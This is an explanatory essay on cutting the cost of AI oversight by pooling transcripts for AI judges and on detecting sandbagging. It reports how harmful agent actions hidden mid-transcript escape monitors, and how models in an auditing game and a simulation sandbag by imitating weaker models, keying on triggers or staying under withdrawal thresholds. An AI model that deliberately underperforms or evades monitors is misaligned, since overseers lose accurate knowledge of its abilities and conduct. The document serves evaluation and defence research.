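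Counting tests are not subject to the 38% limit on yes-or-no pooling, so they could save tests even in a block where half the transcripts are deceptive. A test in which the judge returns only a rough range, such as "none", "a few" or "many", is called semi-quantitative and gives less information than an exact count. Counting tests are also relevant to sandbagging, because a model's average score on a group of tasks is a kind of noisy count.

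## Can an AI judge check many transcripts at once, and does that save money?

Pooling transcripts of realistic length saves very little money, because the judge still has to read all of them. In the running example, pooling by scenario can cut the number of judge runs by about 95% but the amount of text read by only about 8%. Longer prompts also tend to make judges less reliable. Pooling saves more when each test has a large fixed cost, or when the tester can merge the items before most of the work begins, as researchers have already done with images.

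### Pooling images inside a neural network

*Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning* (Liang and Zou, 2020) applied Dorfman's idea to image moderation, which involves finding rare prohibited pictures among user uploads. The test set had 48,800 images, of which about 0.1% showed firearms. A neural network normally processes each image separately, but Liang and Zou changed the network so that one run could detect whether any of up to 16 images showed a firearm.

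The simplest way to merge images is to average them pixel by pixel. This dilutes the signal, since an image with a firearm contributes only half of each pixel's value in a pair and a quarter in a group of four. The method found 92% of the firearms with pairs, but only 64% with groups of four.

Merging later worked much better. A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, which turn pixels into features such as edges and shapes. Liang and Zou ran the first fifth of the layers on each image separately, kept the largest value of each feature across the group, and ran the remaining layers once on the result. Taking the maximum preserves a strong signal from one image, which an average would weaken. This design found every firearm, even in groups of 16. A third design merged the images in stages, first into pairs and then into pairs of pairs, with layers in between.

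The cost per pool stayed low because most of the computation came after the merging. If a share *a* of the work comes before it, an image in a pool of *s* costs

a + (1 − a)/s

of what it would cost alone. The published totals for the second design imply that *a* was about 22%, so an image in a pool of 16 cost about 27% as much as usual, before any retests. No pool size could have brought that below 22%.

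The best result came from merging in stages, with pools of 16 that the tester split repeatedly after a positive. This took 26.4% of the computation of individual testing. The number of network runs fell further, from 48,800 to 6,726, about 14% of the original number, so even here counting tests overstates the saving.

Large pools also raised many false alarms. When Liang and Zou used the same pools of 16 but retested every member of a positive pool individually, they needed 12,576 retests, which means 786 pools tested positive. Only about 50 images in the whole collection showed a firearm, so roughly a quarter of the pools without one must have tested positive. The retests cleared nearly all of the images without firearms, and the final false-positive rate was lower than for individual testing, but the extra retests raised the computation from 26% to 46%. The evidence on missed positives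 is weaker, because finding all of about 50 firearms is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade (2023), in *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation*, trained a similar network to count the prohibited images in a pool. They arranged every 100 images into 50 overlapping pools of eight, with each image in four pools. The network ran its early layers once per image and reused the results in all four pools. This took about 61% of the computation of individual testing, however common prohibited images were. Dorfman's scheme with pools of eight took less computation when firearms were very rare and more when they made up over 5% of the images.

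Dilution also affected the results on their larger test sets, which had up to a million images. Dorfman's scheme and COMP missed more firearms than the counting method did, because a single false negative was enough to clear an image. False negatives were more common at low prevalence, where a positive pool usually contained only one firearm.

In a second task, the network had to find off-topic images of kinds it had not seen in training. It wrongly flagged about 11% of clean pools, compared with 2% in the firearms task. An evaluator who doesn't know in advance what a model's deception will look like probably faces a problem closer to the second task.

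### Many short texts in one prompt

Liang and Zou left text for future work. Later research on language models mostly concerns *batching*, where the model reads several items together and returns a separate answer for each, rather than pooling, where it returns one answer for all of them.

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of batching in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*. They gave eight models 3,962 tweets about content moderation, in batches of 1 to 1,000. The models had to decide, for example, whether each tweet was relevant to the subject and what stance it took. Human coders had already labelled the tweets. For six of the eight models, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt was within two percentage points of accuracy with one tweet, and the cost fell by over 80%. In batches of 250 or more, two OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 percentage points of accuracy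 and often returned output that the researchers' software couldn't read.

These results are encouraging for short texts, but accuracy doesn't show how well a judge finds rare positives. Of the tweets coded for relevance, 59% were relevant. In the running example, only 0.2% of transcripts are deceptive, so a judge that called every transcript honest would be 99.8% accurate. A two-point drop in accuracy could therefore include missing every deceptive transcript. Pipal and colleagues caution that longer documents and harder tasks need separate tests.

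Batching can also shorten a model's written reasoning. In *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025), the total number of tokens per question fell from about 3,800 to 840 when 15 questions shared a prompt, and accuracy improved. (A token, usually a word or part of one, is the unit of text that language models process and companies charge for.) But the models were answering questions, some so easy that long reasoning led to worse answers, so it would be risky to expect the same from a judge looking for a subtle lie. When judges scored translations in batches of up to 16, the quality of the scores fell, according to Slator's *How to Balance Cost and Quality in AI Translation Evaluation*.

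### Many questions about one transcript

Evaluators often want to ask several questions about the same output. Putting them all in one prompt pools the questions rather than the outputs, but it still shows how well a judge handles several decisions at once.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI judges that checked answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria, using either one call for the whole list or a separate call for each criterion. The single call was less accurate in seven of eight settings. With a single call, the smaller judge accepted more criteria as met, especially those in the early and middle parts of the list. The larger judge changed much less.

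Length seems to make this worse. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested six judges on research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and on transcripts of coding agents averaging 49,400. For the reports, checking several criteria per call had small and mixed effects. For the coding transcripts, every judge did worse once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge having to piece each answer together from tool calls, edits, failures and repairs scattered throughout the transcript. Evidence of deception is often scattered too, with the false statement in one place and the fact that contradicts it in another.

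*Read Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes software that processes a document once and then answers each question in a separate stream, so the questions don't mix. On three reading-comprehension datasets, a small model, Llama 3-8B, was as accurate with this method as when asked each question separately, while ordinary batching lost accuracy. For an evaluator with three questions about every transcript, this could save far more than pooling transcripts would. With a 20,000-token transcript and 2,000 tokens of instructions per question, the judge would process 26,000 tokens instead of 66,000.

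### One verdict on a long record

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have pooled finished transcripts from an AI evaluation and measured how often a judge finds a rare positive among them. No one seems to have used known blocks to form such pools, either. Several studies are similar, though, in that they require one verdict on a mostly harmless record.

*Classifier context rot*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, comes closest to testing a judge on pooled transcripts. The researchers joined transcripts in which a coding agent maliciously disables a firewall to clean transcripts of ordinary coding work. They then asked models whether the combined transcript contained any harmful action, which is the OR rule applied to a pool with one positive. When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times as often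 as in the original transcripts. That much harmless activity is equivalent to 40 honest transcripts of 20,000 tokens each.

Judges did worst when the harmful action was in the middle. With 500,000 harmless tokens before it and 100,000 after, a judge without extended reasoning detected only 5% of cases. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better. Reminders after each tool call helped judges notice obvious attacks but not subtler ones.

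A real pool might do somewhat better than this. The prompt presented the record as one dialogue, but an evaluator could number the transcripts and tell the judge to consider each in turn. Newer models may also handle long prompts better. But a lie may be harder to detect than a command that disables a firewall, because the command is visible at one point in the record, while the judge may have to compare two distant passages to notice the lie.

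Judges also differ in how they respond to length. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models on agent transcripts of up to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short transcripts but barely better than chance on long ones. Their results on short transcripts did not predict this drop, so an evaluator has to test a judge on inputs as long as the intended pool. In *Paranoid Monitors*, standard judges gave harmless records higher suspicion scores than malicious ones once the records exceeded 30,000 tokens. A pool of two 20,000-token transcripts would exceed that length.

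Detection also depends on how much of the text is harmful. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) varied the share of harmful sentences in prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens. The models, older ones from the LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral families, did best when about a quarter of the text was harmful and worse when harmful sentences were very sparse. This gives some support to pooling by scenario because, if failures cluster, the judge sees several deceptive runs together. The models also recognised explicit harm more consistently than implicit harm, which is a bad sign for finding deception.

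A longer record can also produce more false alarms. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), judges gave one verdict on each sequence of one to eight actions that an agent proposed. As the sequences grew from one action to eight, the main judge's detection rate rose from 76.5% to 97%, but its false-alarm rate on one set of clean sequences also rose, from 42% to 93.5%. The false-alarm rate was roughly a third as high on another set. Two other judges rejected every eight-action sequence, whether or not it was clean.

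Part of the explanation may be that false alarms accumulate. If a judge has a 42% chance of wrongly objecting to each action, and its errors are independent, it would raise at least one false alarm over eight actions almost 99% of the time. Even a judge that wrongly flags only 2% of honest transcripts would flag a third of clean pools of 20 if its errors were independent across transcripts.

An evaluator who wants to try pooling should compare matched pools. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and subtracted the judge's flag rate on the clean originals from its flag rate on the faulty versions. For pools, the evaluator could place a known deceptive transcript among nine honest ones, then replace it with an honest run of the same scenario. If the judge flags both versions equally often, it isn't detecting the deception, even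 if it flags most of the pools that contain it.

*Using chunked monitoring to detect deception* proposes splitting a single long transcript into smaller pieces for the judge, which is the opposite of pooling. If one transcript is already too long to judge reliably, judging ten together is unlikely to help.

### The cost of reading

Language model providers charge for every token, so a pooled test of transcripts costs more when the pool is larger, unlike a pooled blood test.

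Suppose the instruction is *c* tokens long and each transcript is *d* tokens long. Judging a transcript alone takes c + d input tokens. In a pool of *s*, the transcripts share one instruction, so each accounts for c/s + d. The share of input that pooling saves, before any retests, is

(1 − 1/s) × c/(c + d).

Putting several texts in one prompt removes only the repeated copies of the instruction. With a 1,000-token instruction and ten texts of 50 tokens, the input falls from 10,500 tokens to 1,500, a saving of 86%, which is why batching works so well for tweets. With a 2,000-token instruction and ten transcripts of 20,000 tokens, the input falls from 220,000 tokens to 202,000, a saving of 8%, and even an unlimited pool could save only 9%.

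The next table applies these lengths to the running example of 10,000 transcripts, 20 of them deceptive, and assumes a perfect judge. It uses the earlier test counts for the last two designs.

| Design | Judge runs | Input tokens | Compared with judging singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each transcript alone | 10,000 | 220 million | n/a |
| Random pools of 10, then single retests | up to 1,200 | up to 206 million | 6% less |
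| Pools by scenario, scattered failures | 900 | 210 million | 5% less |
| Pools by scenario, two half-blocks | 540 | 202 million | 8% less |
| Pools by scenario, one whole block | 520 | 201 million | 8% less |
| Hwang's method, pools of 256 | up to 219 | up to 404 million | up to 84% more |
| Fixed overlapping pools for COMP | 383 | about 2.6 billion | about 12 times as much |

The designs that need the fewest tests can be the most expensive. Hwang's method splits each positive pool, so the judge has to reread much of it, and each initial pool of 256 transcripts would be over five million tokens long. The fixed design puts every transcript into about 13 pools, so the judge reads each transcript about 13 times.

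Those repeated readings may add little reliability, because judges repeat their own mistakes. Mohammadi's judge flagged one of four invented promises every time but flagged the other three only once in 42 cases. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit of asking the same judge repeatedly came from the first three to five votes.

False alarms can easily wipe out the small saving from Dorfman's scheme. With pools of ten, the evaluator loses money if the judge wrongly flags more than about 6% of clean pools. A judge with a 2% false-alarm rate on single transcripts would wrongly flag about 18% of clean pools if each transcript added an independent 2% risk, and the evaluation would then cost 12% more than judging each transcript alone.

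Unlike a blood test, an AI judge can be asked to list which transcripts in a pool look deceptive, so the evaluator can reread only those. The list takes a few extra output tokens and gives far more information than a yes or a no. If the judge can list them reliably, the evaluator has little reason to use complex pooling designs that work out which transcripts are positive from pool results. If it can't, its verdict on the whole pool may also be unreliable.

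The choice of judge affects the bill far more than pooling does. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models on 2,904 coding transcripts with inserted failures, one transcript at a time. A verdict cost about $0.04 with Gemini 3 Flash, $0.42 with Opus 4.8 and $0.89 with a combination of three strong models. At those prices, judging 10,000 transcripts one at a time would cost between $400 and $8,900. An 8% saving from pooling would be worth at most about $700, while switching from Opus 4.8 to Gemini 3 Flash would save $3,800. Apollo Research also found that averaging two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one. But it measured agreement with severity scores from other models, so this doesn't show that cheap judges find rare deception equally well.

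Pooling saves even less when the provider discounts repeated text. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for an instruction it has already processed, the 8% saving on ten long transcripts falls to less than 1%.

### When pooling would save money

Pooling becomes worthwhile again when the items are short. If the evaluator only needs to check final answers or single messages, the instruction may be longer than the text being checked. When the instruction and each item are the same length, checking ten items in one pool uses 45% less input than checking them separately.

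A cheap model can first reduce each transcript to a 200-token summary. An expensive judge with a 2,000-token instruction then needs 22 million input tokens to check 10,000 summaries one at a time, or 4 million to check them in pools of ten. Most of the saving comes from the summaries, since the judge would have needed 220 million tokens for the full transcripts. But the cheap model still has to read every full transcript, and it could give its own verdicts for about the same price.

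The greater danger is that the summary leaves out the evidence. Mohammadi showed a judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply, and tested it on four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. The judge appeared to catch between 34% and 76% of these faults, but it flagged the clean runs exactly as often because its input was identical. A summary would also hide deception that shows up only in a tool call. *Parthenon Law* (2026), a study of AI agents doing legal work, found that document summaries did not make up for the accuracy lost on long inputs. Results were worst when the agent treated the summaries as a substitute for the originals, so a summary is probably safer as an index to passages that the judge then reads in full. Dubois and colleagues suggest that human readers look at only the start and end of some transcripts, but this can miss whatever happened in the middle.

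The nearest equivalent of neural group testing would be to merge the judge's internal representations of several transcripts. If the first fifth of a language model's layers processed each transcript separately and the rest processed the merged result, the cost per transcript could in principle fall to little more than a fifth of the cost of judging each one separately. This would require new training and is harder than merging images, because transcripts differ in length and their words don't line up the way the cells of two same-sized images do.

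The method of merging would also matter. Anthropic has tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes that averaged the activity over all tokens did worse on long inputs because noise obscured a small amount of dangerous content. Pixel averaging fails in a similar way. An exponential moving average, which gives more weight to recent tokens, was meant to fix the problem in probes.

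A high fixed cost per test would also help pooling save money. The eight models that Pipal and colleagues used cost four to eight times as much per output token as per input token, so long reasoning adds substantially to the cost of reading a transcript. Suppose a judge writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning per verdict, at five times the input price. Judging a transcript alone then costs the equivalent of 37,000 input tokens. If a pool of ten gets the same 3,000 tokens of reasoning in total, each transcript costs the equivalent of 21,700 input tokens, a saving of 41%. But each transcript gets a tenth of the reasoning, and in *Classifier context rot* more reasoning usually helped judges catch more attacks. If the judge instead reasons for 3,000 tokens about every transcript in the pool, the saving shrinks to about 5%.

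The fixed cost is more clearly worth sharing when it pays for something other than examining individual transcripts. Examples include an investigation that needs a specially prepared computer environment and a training run that can bring out a model's hidden ability on many tasks at once.

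## Can pooling reveal sandbagging?

A judge can sometimes recognise deception from a single transcript, but a single wrong answer usually doesn't show sandbagging, because honest models make mistakes too. The OR rule therefore works poorly for sandbagging. If an honest model solves 80% of tasks, a pool of ten contains at least one wrong answer 89% of the time, and a pool of 40 nearly always does. An evaluator who treated every pool with a wrong answer as positive would investigate almost all of them.

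To detect sandbagging, the evaluator looks for a gap between the model's score on a pool of tasks and the score it could reach, so the test is a noisy version of the counting tests described earlier. Pooling can expose this gap if the sandbagged tasks fall mostly into one pool and the evaluator knows roughly what the model should score.

### A gap in the score

Suppose an evaluator runs a model on 400 tasks, in ten blocks of 40, and expects it to solve 80% of them, or 320. If the results are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √(400 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 8. Now suppose the model sandbags on one block and solves only 40% of it, or about 16 tasks. With about 288 of the other 360 tasks solved, its total is about 304. That is two standard deviations below the expected total, and an honest model would score that low about 3% of the time.

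The block's score on its own is much more revealing. The expected score is 32, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so a score of 16 is more than six standard deviations below expectation. An honest model would score this low on a given block about once in 28 million evaluations.

Both comparisons involve the same 16 missing answers. The larger pool adds random variation from tasks on which the model did its best:

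| Pool | Expected score | Average score with sandbagging | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbagged block (40 tasks) | 32 | 16 | 6.3 |
| That block and one other (80) | 64 | 48 | 4.5 |
| That block and three others (160) | 128 | 112 | 3.2 |
| All ten blocks (400) | 320 | 304 | 2.0 |
| 40 tasks drawn at random | 32 | 30.4 | 0.6 |

Random pools are the worst choice here. Each contains about four sandbagged tasks, which lower its score by less than two points.

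Grouping the scores saves no runs in this example, because the evaluator has already run all 400 tasks, but it makes each run more informative, so fewer runs may be enough. Suppose the evaluator runs only 20 tasks from each block and flags any block with ten or fewer correct answers. This takes 200 runs and flags the sandbagged block about 87% of the time. An honest model would have a block flagged less than 3% of the time. Looking only at the total score for all 400 tasks would catch the sandbagging about 62% of the time, with a higher false-alarm rate of nearly 5%.

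If an honest model's errors also cluster by block, its block scores vary more than these calculations assume, so a low score is weaker evidence of sandbagging.

### When nobody knows the block

An evaluator may not know what the sandbagged tasks have in common, such as their subject, their difficulty or the tools they require. Trying more groupings gives an honest model more chances to look suspicious, so the evaluator has to require a larger gap. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, a group must score about 2.6 standard deviations below its expected score if the evaluator tries ten groupings, 3.9 for a thousand and 5.3 for a million. An honest model would score as low as the sandbagged block about once in 28 million times by chance, so the block would still stand out among a thousand groupings, but it would no longer meet the threshold after about 1.4 million.

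An unrestricted search for low-scoring groups cannot reveal sandbagging, because it can find such groups even when the model is honest. There are about 2 × 10⁵⁵ ways to choose 40 tasks from 400. If an honest model solves 320 tasks, the evaluator can split the 80 it fails into two groups of 40 that each score zero. The evaluator therefore has to fix the groups before anyone sees the scores.

Alternatively, the evaluator can use half of the tasks to look for a suspicious group and the other half to check it. The sandbagged block would have about 20 tasks in the second half, and the model would score about 8 on them instead of the expected 16. An honest model would score that low about once in 10,000 checks. This evidence is far weaker than that from a block known in advance, but it is still strong if the search in the first half found the right group. If only half of the tasks in a group of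 40 are sandbagged, the gap between the expected and actual scores over all 40 tasks falls from 6.3 standard deviations to 3.2.

### Where the expected score comes from

The expected accuracy of 80% was an assumption. If the model's honest accuracy were 76%, the expected total would be 304 and the gap in the total would disappear. The same error would change the expected score of the sandbagged block by fewer than two tasks. A poor estimate of the model's ability can therefore account for a small gap spread over the whole evaluation while leaving most of a large gap in one block unexplained. Running every task more often reduces random variation but doesn't correct the estimate.

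One way to get an expected score is to model honest and strategic behaviour mathematically. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) simulates an agent that takes 50 tests of dangerous capability. On each test, the agent chooses among five kinds of response, whose average danger scores range from 2.4 to 78.4. If its running total reaches a threshold, the evaluators withdraw it. Otherwise they release it, and it can do as it likes for a further period. The agent's best strategy is often to choose the most dangerous kind of response for a while, then switch to less dangerous ones to stay below the threshold.

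Dyer and colleagues then tested whether a sequence of scores fitted this strategy better than honest incompetence, which they modelled as an agent that always chose the least dangerous response. With a lenient threshold of 500 points, the test separated the two almost perfectly. With a threshold of 100 points and 100 steps of freedom after release, the test was almost useless. Under the stricter threshold, a sandbagger must also choose the least dangerous response nearly all the time, so its scores look the same as the incompetent agent's.

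To use the test, an evaluator must know the probability of every score under both explanations, which is unlikely for a real language model. The simulation also shows that sandbagging doesn't have to follow subject blocks. An agent that is keeping its total below a limit can fail any task once it gets close, and grouping by subject would then add little.

### The auditing game

A more practical approach is to compare the model with one that the evaluator trusts. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tried this among other methods in an auditing game published in December 2025. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to find the sandbaggers. The blue team could compare each model with a small trusted model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but not with the other four. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging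 of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model, and provide understandable evidence.

The evaluations covered reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), programming (BigCodeBench), difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), hacking challenges (Intercode CTF) and tic-tac-toe. The last two columns give the blue team's probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team made | Sandbagging? | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
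|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A large model that imitates the small trusted one unless it sees a password | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A large model that does badly on hacking challenges when tool descriptions have the usual indentation | Yes, on one evaluation | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | A model that overuses double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | A model that sometimes changes language while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
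| Yew | The small trusted model, with extra layers that do nothing | No | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It judged only Oak correctly and recommended Cedar, a sandbagger, as the one model fit for deployment. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could train the models. It then judged Cedar and Maple correctly but reversed its correct judgment of Oak, so it still got three of the five wrong.

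Much of the trouble came from wrong expectations. Yew was only as capable as the trusted model, but it appeared larger, so the blue team expected more from it and mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging. The trusted model also scored 97% at tic-tac-toe, better than some larger models, which could make an honest large model look as if it was holding back. Cedar, by contrast, benefited from having learned to reproduce the trusted model's answers, which made its mistakes look like those of a weaker model.

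Reading transcripts worked better in an easier trial game, where it exposed one of two sandbaggers without any false accusations. That sandbagger had been trained on the answers of a model told to underperform, and some of its mistakes were obviously deliberate. In the final game, the blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. An automated investigator found Baobab suspicious, partly because its score of 49.9% on the science questions was so close to 50%.

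Changing the prompt was just as misleading. The blue team tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, hoping that only a sandbagger would improve much. Benign models often gained at least as much as Cedar. Oak's eight-point gain on the hacking challenges was the main reason for the one correct verdict in the first phase.

Probes of the models' internal activity did better. They consistently indicated deception in Cedar but also reacted to double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them. After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the models' weights. On sandbagged tasks, the best score with noise averaged about 9% above the original, compared with 4% on other tasks, but the difference was too inconsistent to identify a sandbagger.

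### Why one demonstration was enough

Training on a correct demonstration was the most effective method. For each model and evaluation, the blue team trained the tested model many times on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task that the tested model found difficult. It then kept the version that scored highest on the evaluation. Cedar always did better with this method than with its password. The blue team ran out of time before training Oak on the hacking challenges, but in a later test the method raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points.

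One example can probably change a rule about when a model uses knowledge it already has, though it cannot teach the model graduate-level science. Cedar had learned to answer like a weaker model whenever the password was missing, and a correct answer without the password contradicts that rule. Earlier experiments with password-locked models also brought out hidden ability with very few examples. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons to sandbag may be harder to change. It might perform well whenever it suspects it is in training and still underperform elsewhere.

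Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and the trusted model gained ten on some of the reasoning puzzles. Keeping the best of several trained versions also favours lucky scores. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so the models could copy the winning moves. Oak's gain of about 35 points was much larger than the 13 points its password unlocked, so the score after training can exaggerate how much a model was sandbagging.

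This is less of a problem for an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do, whatever the reason for its low score. Taylor and colleagues recommend using this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, because it is harder to prove that a model was sandbagging.

### One training run for many tasks

Each elicitation training run takes a lot of work however many tasks it covers, because the evaluator must set it up, supervise it and test the resulting model. Sharing a run between several blocks of tasks would therefore save considerable work.

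Suppose an evaluator has 40 blocks, preparing demonstrations takes one hour per block, and each training run takes ten hours of work. Running each block separately takes 440 hours. If each run includes demonstrations from eight blocks, the evaluator needs only five runs, and the total falls to 90 hours. If a pool is positive, testing the trained model on all eight blocks shows which scores rose, so the evaluator doesn't need a long search. Confirming one suspicious block with its own training run would add ten hours.

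In the auditing game, each of these runs used a demonstration from a single task, so the results don't show whether eight demonstrations would work equally well together. More demonstrations could also teach honest models more and cause more false alarms, so the blue team chose to use only one. Pooling also would not have removed all of the team's time pressure, because the team had not yet built a way to train models on tasks that involved tools.

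Treating the blocks as separate items is also a problem, because training on one task can unlock others. A demonstration from the science questions raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking challenges and by 41 points at tic-tac-toe. Unlike a blood test, this test changes items outside the pool. The evaluator can keep these effects from carrying over between runs by starting each run from a saved copy of the original model, but within a run, a score can still rise on a block that contributed no demonstration.

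This may help detection. One demonstration was enough to expose Cedar's sandbagging on several evaluations, so an evaluator facing such a model might need only one training run. But demonstrations from the reasoning puzzles and programming tasks did not change Oak's hacking score, and the blue team took this as evidence that Oak was honest. A model that sandbags narrowly can therefore escape detection unless every block has its own demonstration in some pool.

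A gain on an untrained task doesn't prove sandbagging either. A programming demonstration raised the trusted model's score on some reasoning puzzles by ten points, as much as a demonstration from the puzzles did.

### Several tasks in one prompt

Combining tasks in one prompt takes much less compute than training, but it can also lower an honest model's score, as the REST experiments showed. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* measured this loss on tasks that each model had solved in all three attempts when the tasks were given separately. With ten GPQA Diamond questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5 lost about seven percentage points. In the earlier example, a seven-point loss on the 320 tasks the model can solve would remove about 22 correct answers, more than the 16 it hid by sandbagging.

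The losses are also concentrated in a way that resembles sandbagging. In open-weight models, the amount of reasoning per task typically fell roughly in proportion to k^−0.54, where k is the number of tasks in the prompt. At ten tasks, each got about 29% of its usual reasoning. This hurt tasks that need long reasoning most, and largely the same tasks failed when the researchers changed how they were grouped and ordered. For a given model, the correlation between the losses at different pool sizes was 0.81.

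An evaluator could therefore find a stable block of low scores in an honest model, and mixing the tasks differently would not remove it. A trusted reference model would not help much, because the correlation between different models was only 0.24. The evaluator would have to measure how much the tested model's score on each task drops when the task is pooled, by running many tasks both alone and in pools. But a sandbagging model may underperform in both conditions.

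Pan and colleagues also found that models generally did better on questions near the start of a prompt and scored higher when the easier questions came first. DeepSeek-R1 often did not work on some of the later questions. To balance these effects, the researchers put every question in every position once. This takes as many prompts as there are questions, so 400 tasks in pools of ten would still require 400 prompts, each about ten times as long as a single-task prompt.

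*Reasoning Under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues, 2025), the batching study mentioned earlier, found a gain instead of a loss. It tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on 13 benchmarks, with 100 questions from each. Average accuracy rose from 75.0% with one question per prompt to 78.2% with 15, partly because a model given one question sometimes used up its token budget without answering, which counted as a failure. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* started with tasks that the models already solved reliably, so it could find losses but hardly any gains. Pooling may therefore raise some scores and lower others, and either change makes an expected score calculated from single tasks unreliable.

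Shorter reasoning could also remove evidence of sandbagging. Srivastava and colleagues counted 21 hedging phrases, such as "wait" and "let me double-check", when the model answered questions singly, and only one when it answered them in a batch. A model that would normally write down its decision to underperform might omit that statement in a batch and still give the wrong answer.

When pooled tasks require tools, a wrong answer may also depend on which tasks shared the prompt. *CORPGEN* (2026) reports that agents do much worse when they have to manage several tasks at once, and that information from one task can interfere with reasoning about another.

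### When the model recognises the test

Sandbagging is strategic only if the model has some idea that its performance matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied helped to distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary ones. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that recognising a test can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

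Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognition and its effect on behaviour as separate questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes mixed evidence about that effect. In one study, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions, but Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Research cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) suggests that models are more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations, so recognising a test may have less effect on their answers to ordinary benchmark questions.

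According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

Whether a model recognizes a test varies from prompt to prompt, so pooling tasks could affect recognition. Ten unrelated benchmark questions in one message look more like an exam than a normal request. One question about a dangerous subject might also lead a model to treat the nine harmless questions beside it as part of a test. No published study seems to have tested either possibility. Pooling could also hide sandbagging by changing the format of a prompt. Oak underperformed when tool descriptions had the usual indentation, so a pooled prompt that formatted them differently might have accidentally restored its full performance.

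Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, showed how strongly context can matter. They gave the model Kimi K2.6 ordinary data-analysis questions, either alone or with a note that the questions belonged to a dangerous-capability evaluation and that the model had already reached the highest score it could get without being trained further to remove its abilities. A system prompt gave the model the goal of helping users and told it to underperform covertly on such evaluations.

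The model deliberately gave wrong answers to 43% of the questions with the note and never sandbagged without it. In about half of the runs, the model expressed doubt about the note in its reasoning, and it then usually answered honestly. The researchers next trained the model on invented documents that described the evaluation and its consequences as real. Sandbagging then rose to 96% with the note and stayed at zero without it.

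The design avoids much of the difficulty with expected scores because Haroen and colleagues counted only questions that the same model had answered correctly without the note. A judge also read the model's reasoning to check that each wrong answer was deliberate. Without access to that reasoning, an evaluator could still compare the model's scores with and without the note.

The training worked somewhat like a pooled test, in that one run took a large upfront effort but affected behaviour on all the questions. It also raised sandbagging from 47% to 86% across six other versions of the prompt. This method detects whether the model would sandbag if it believed a test had serious consequences, but it doesn't identify which earlier evaluations the model had sandbagged. The system prompt also told the model to underperform, so the percentages don't estimate how often Kimi K2.6 would do so without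 being told to.

The same question was negative without the note and often positive with it. In a pool, the note for one question could affect the answers to all the others, and a reader could not tell from a low total which questions the model would have sandbagged if asked each one separately.

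## Do the failures of AI models come in blocks that a tester can know beforehand?

Some failures come in blocks that a tester can identify beforehand. Runs of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, even when failures are rare, and variants of one template often fail for a shared reason. Subject labels such as "physics" or "law" seem to predict shared failures less well. Deception depends heavily on features that can appear in any subject, such as a reward for good results, and an evaluator can group tests by these features only after thinking of them. Most measurements concern ordinary mistakes, unsafe answers or open cheating, and no published study appears to report how strongly deceptive transcripts cluster by scenario.

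### Why failures are unlikely to be independent

Dorfman's calculation treated each draftee's infection as independent of the others. It is hard to assume the same of lies in 10,000 transcripts, because the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, produce them all. Only the prompt, the environment's responses and the random choices in generating text differ between runs.

Before testing begins, the evaluator has a list of prompts and templates but no list of triggers, which are features that set off the behaviour wherever they appear. Repeated runs of one scenario share their whole prompt. Different prompts can share a template or a subject, for example when an evaluator writes one reporting task and fills in the names of 30 companies. Prompts with nothing else in common can share a trigger. For example, a model that lies whenever the truth would get it replaced may lie in a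 medical scenario, a financial one and a coding one, and stay honest in every scenario without that threat.

### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how closely items in the same block resemble each other. If B is the variance between blocks and W is the variance within them, then

ICC = B / (B + W).

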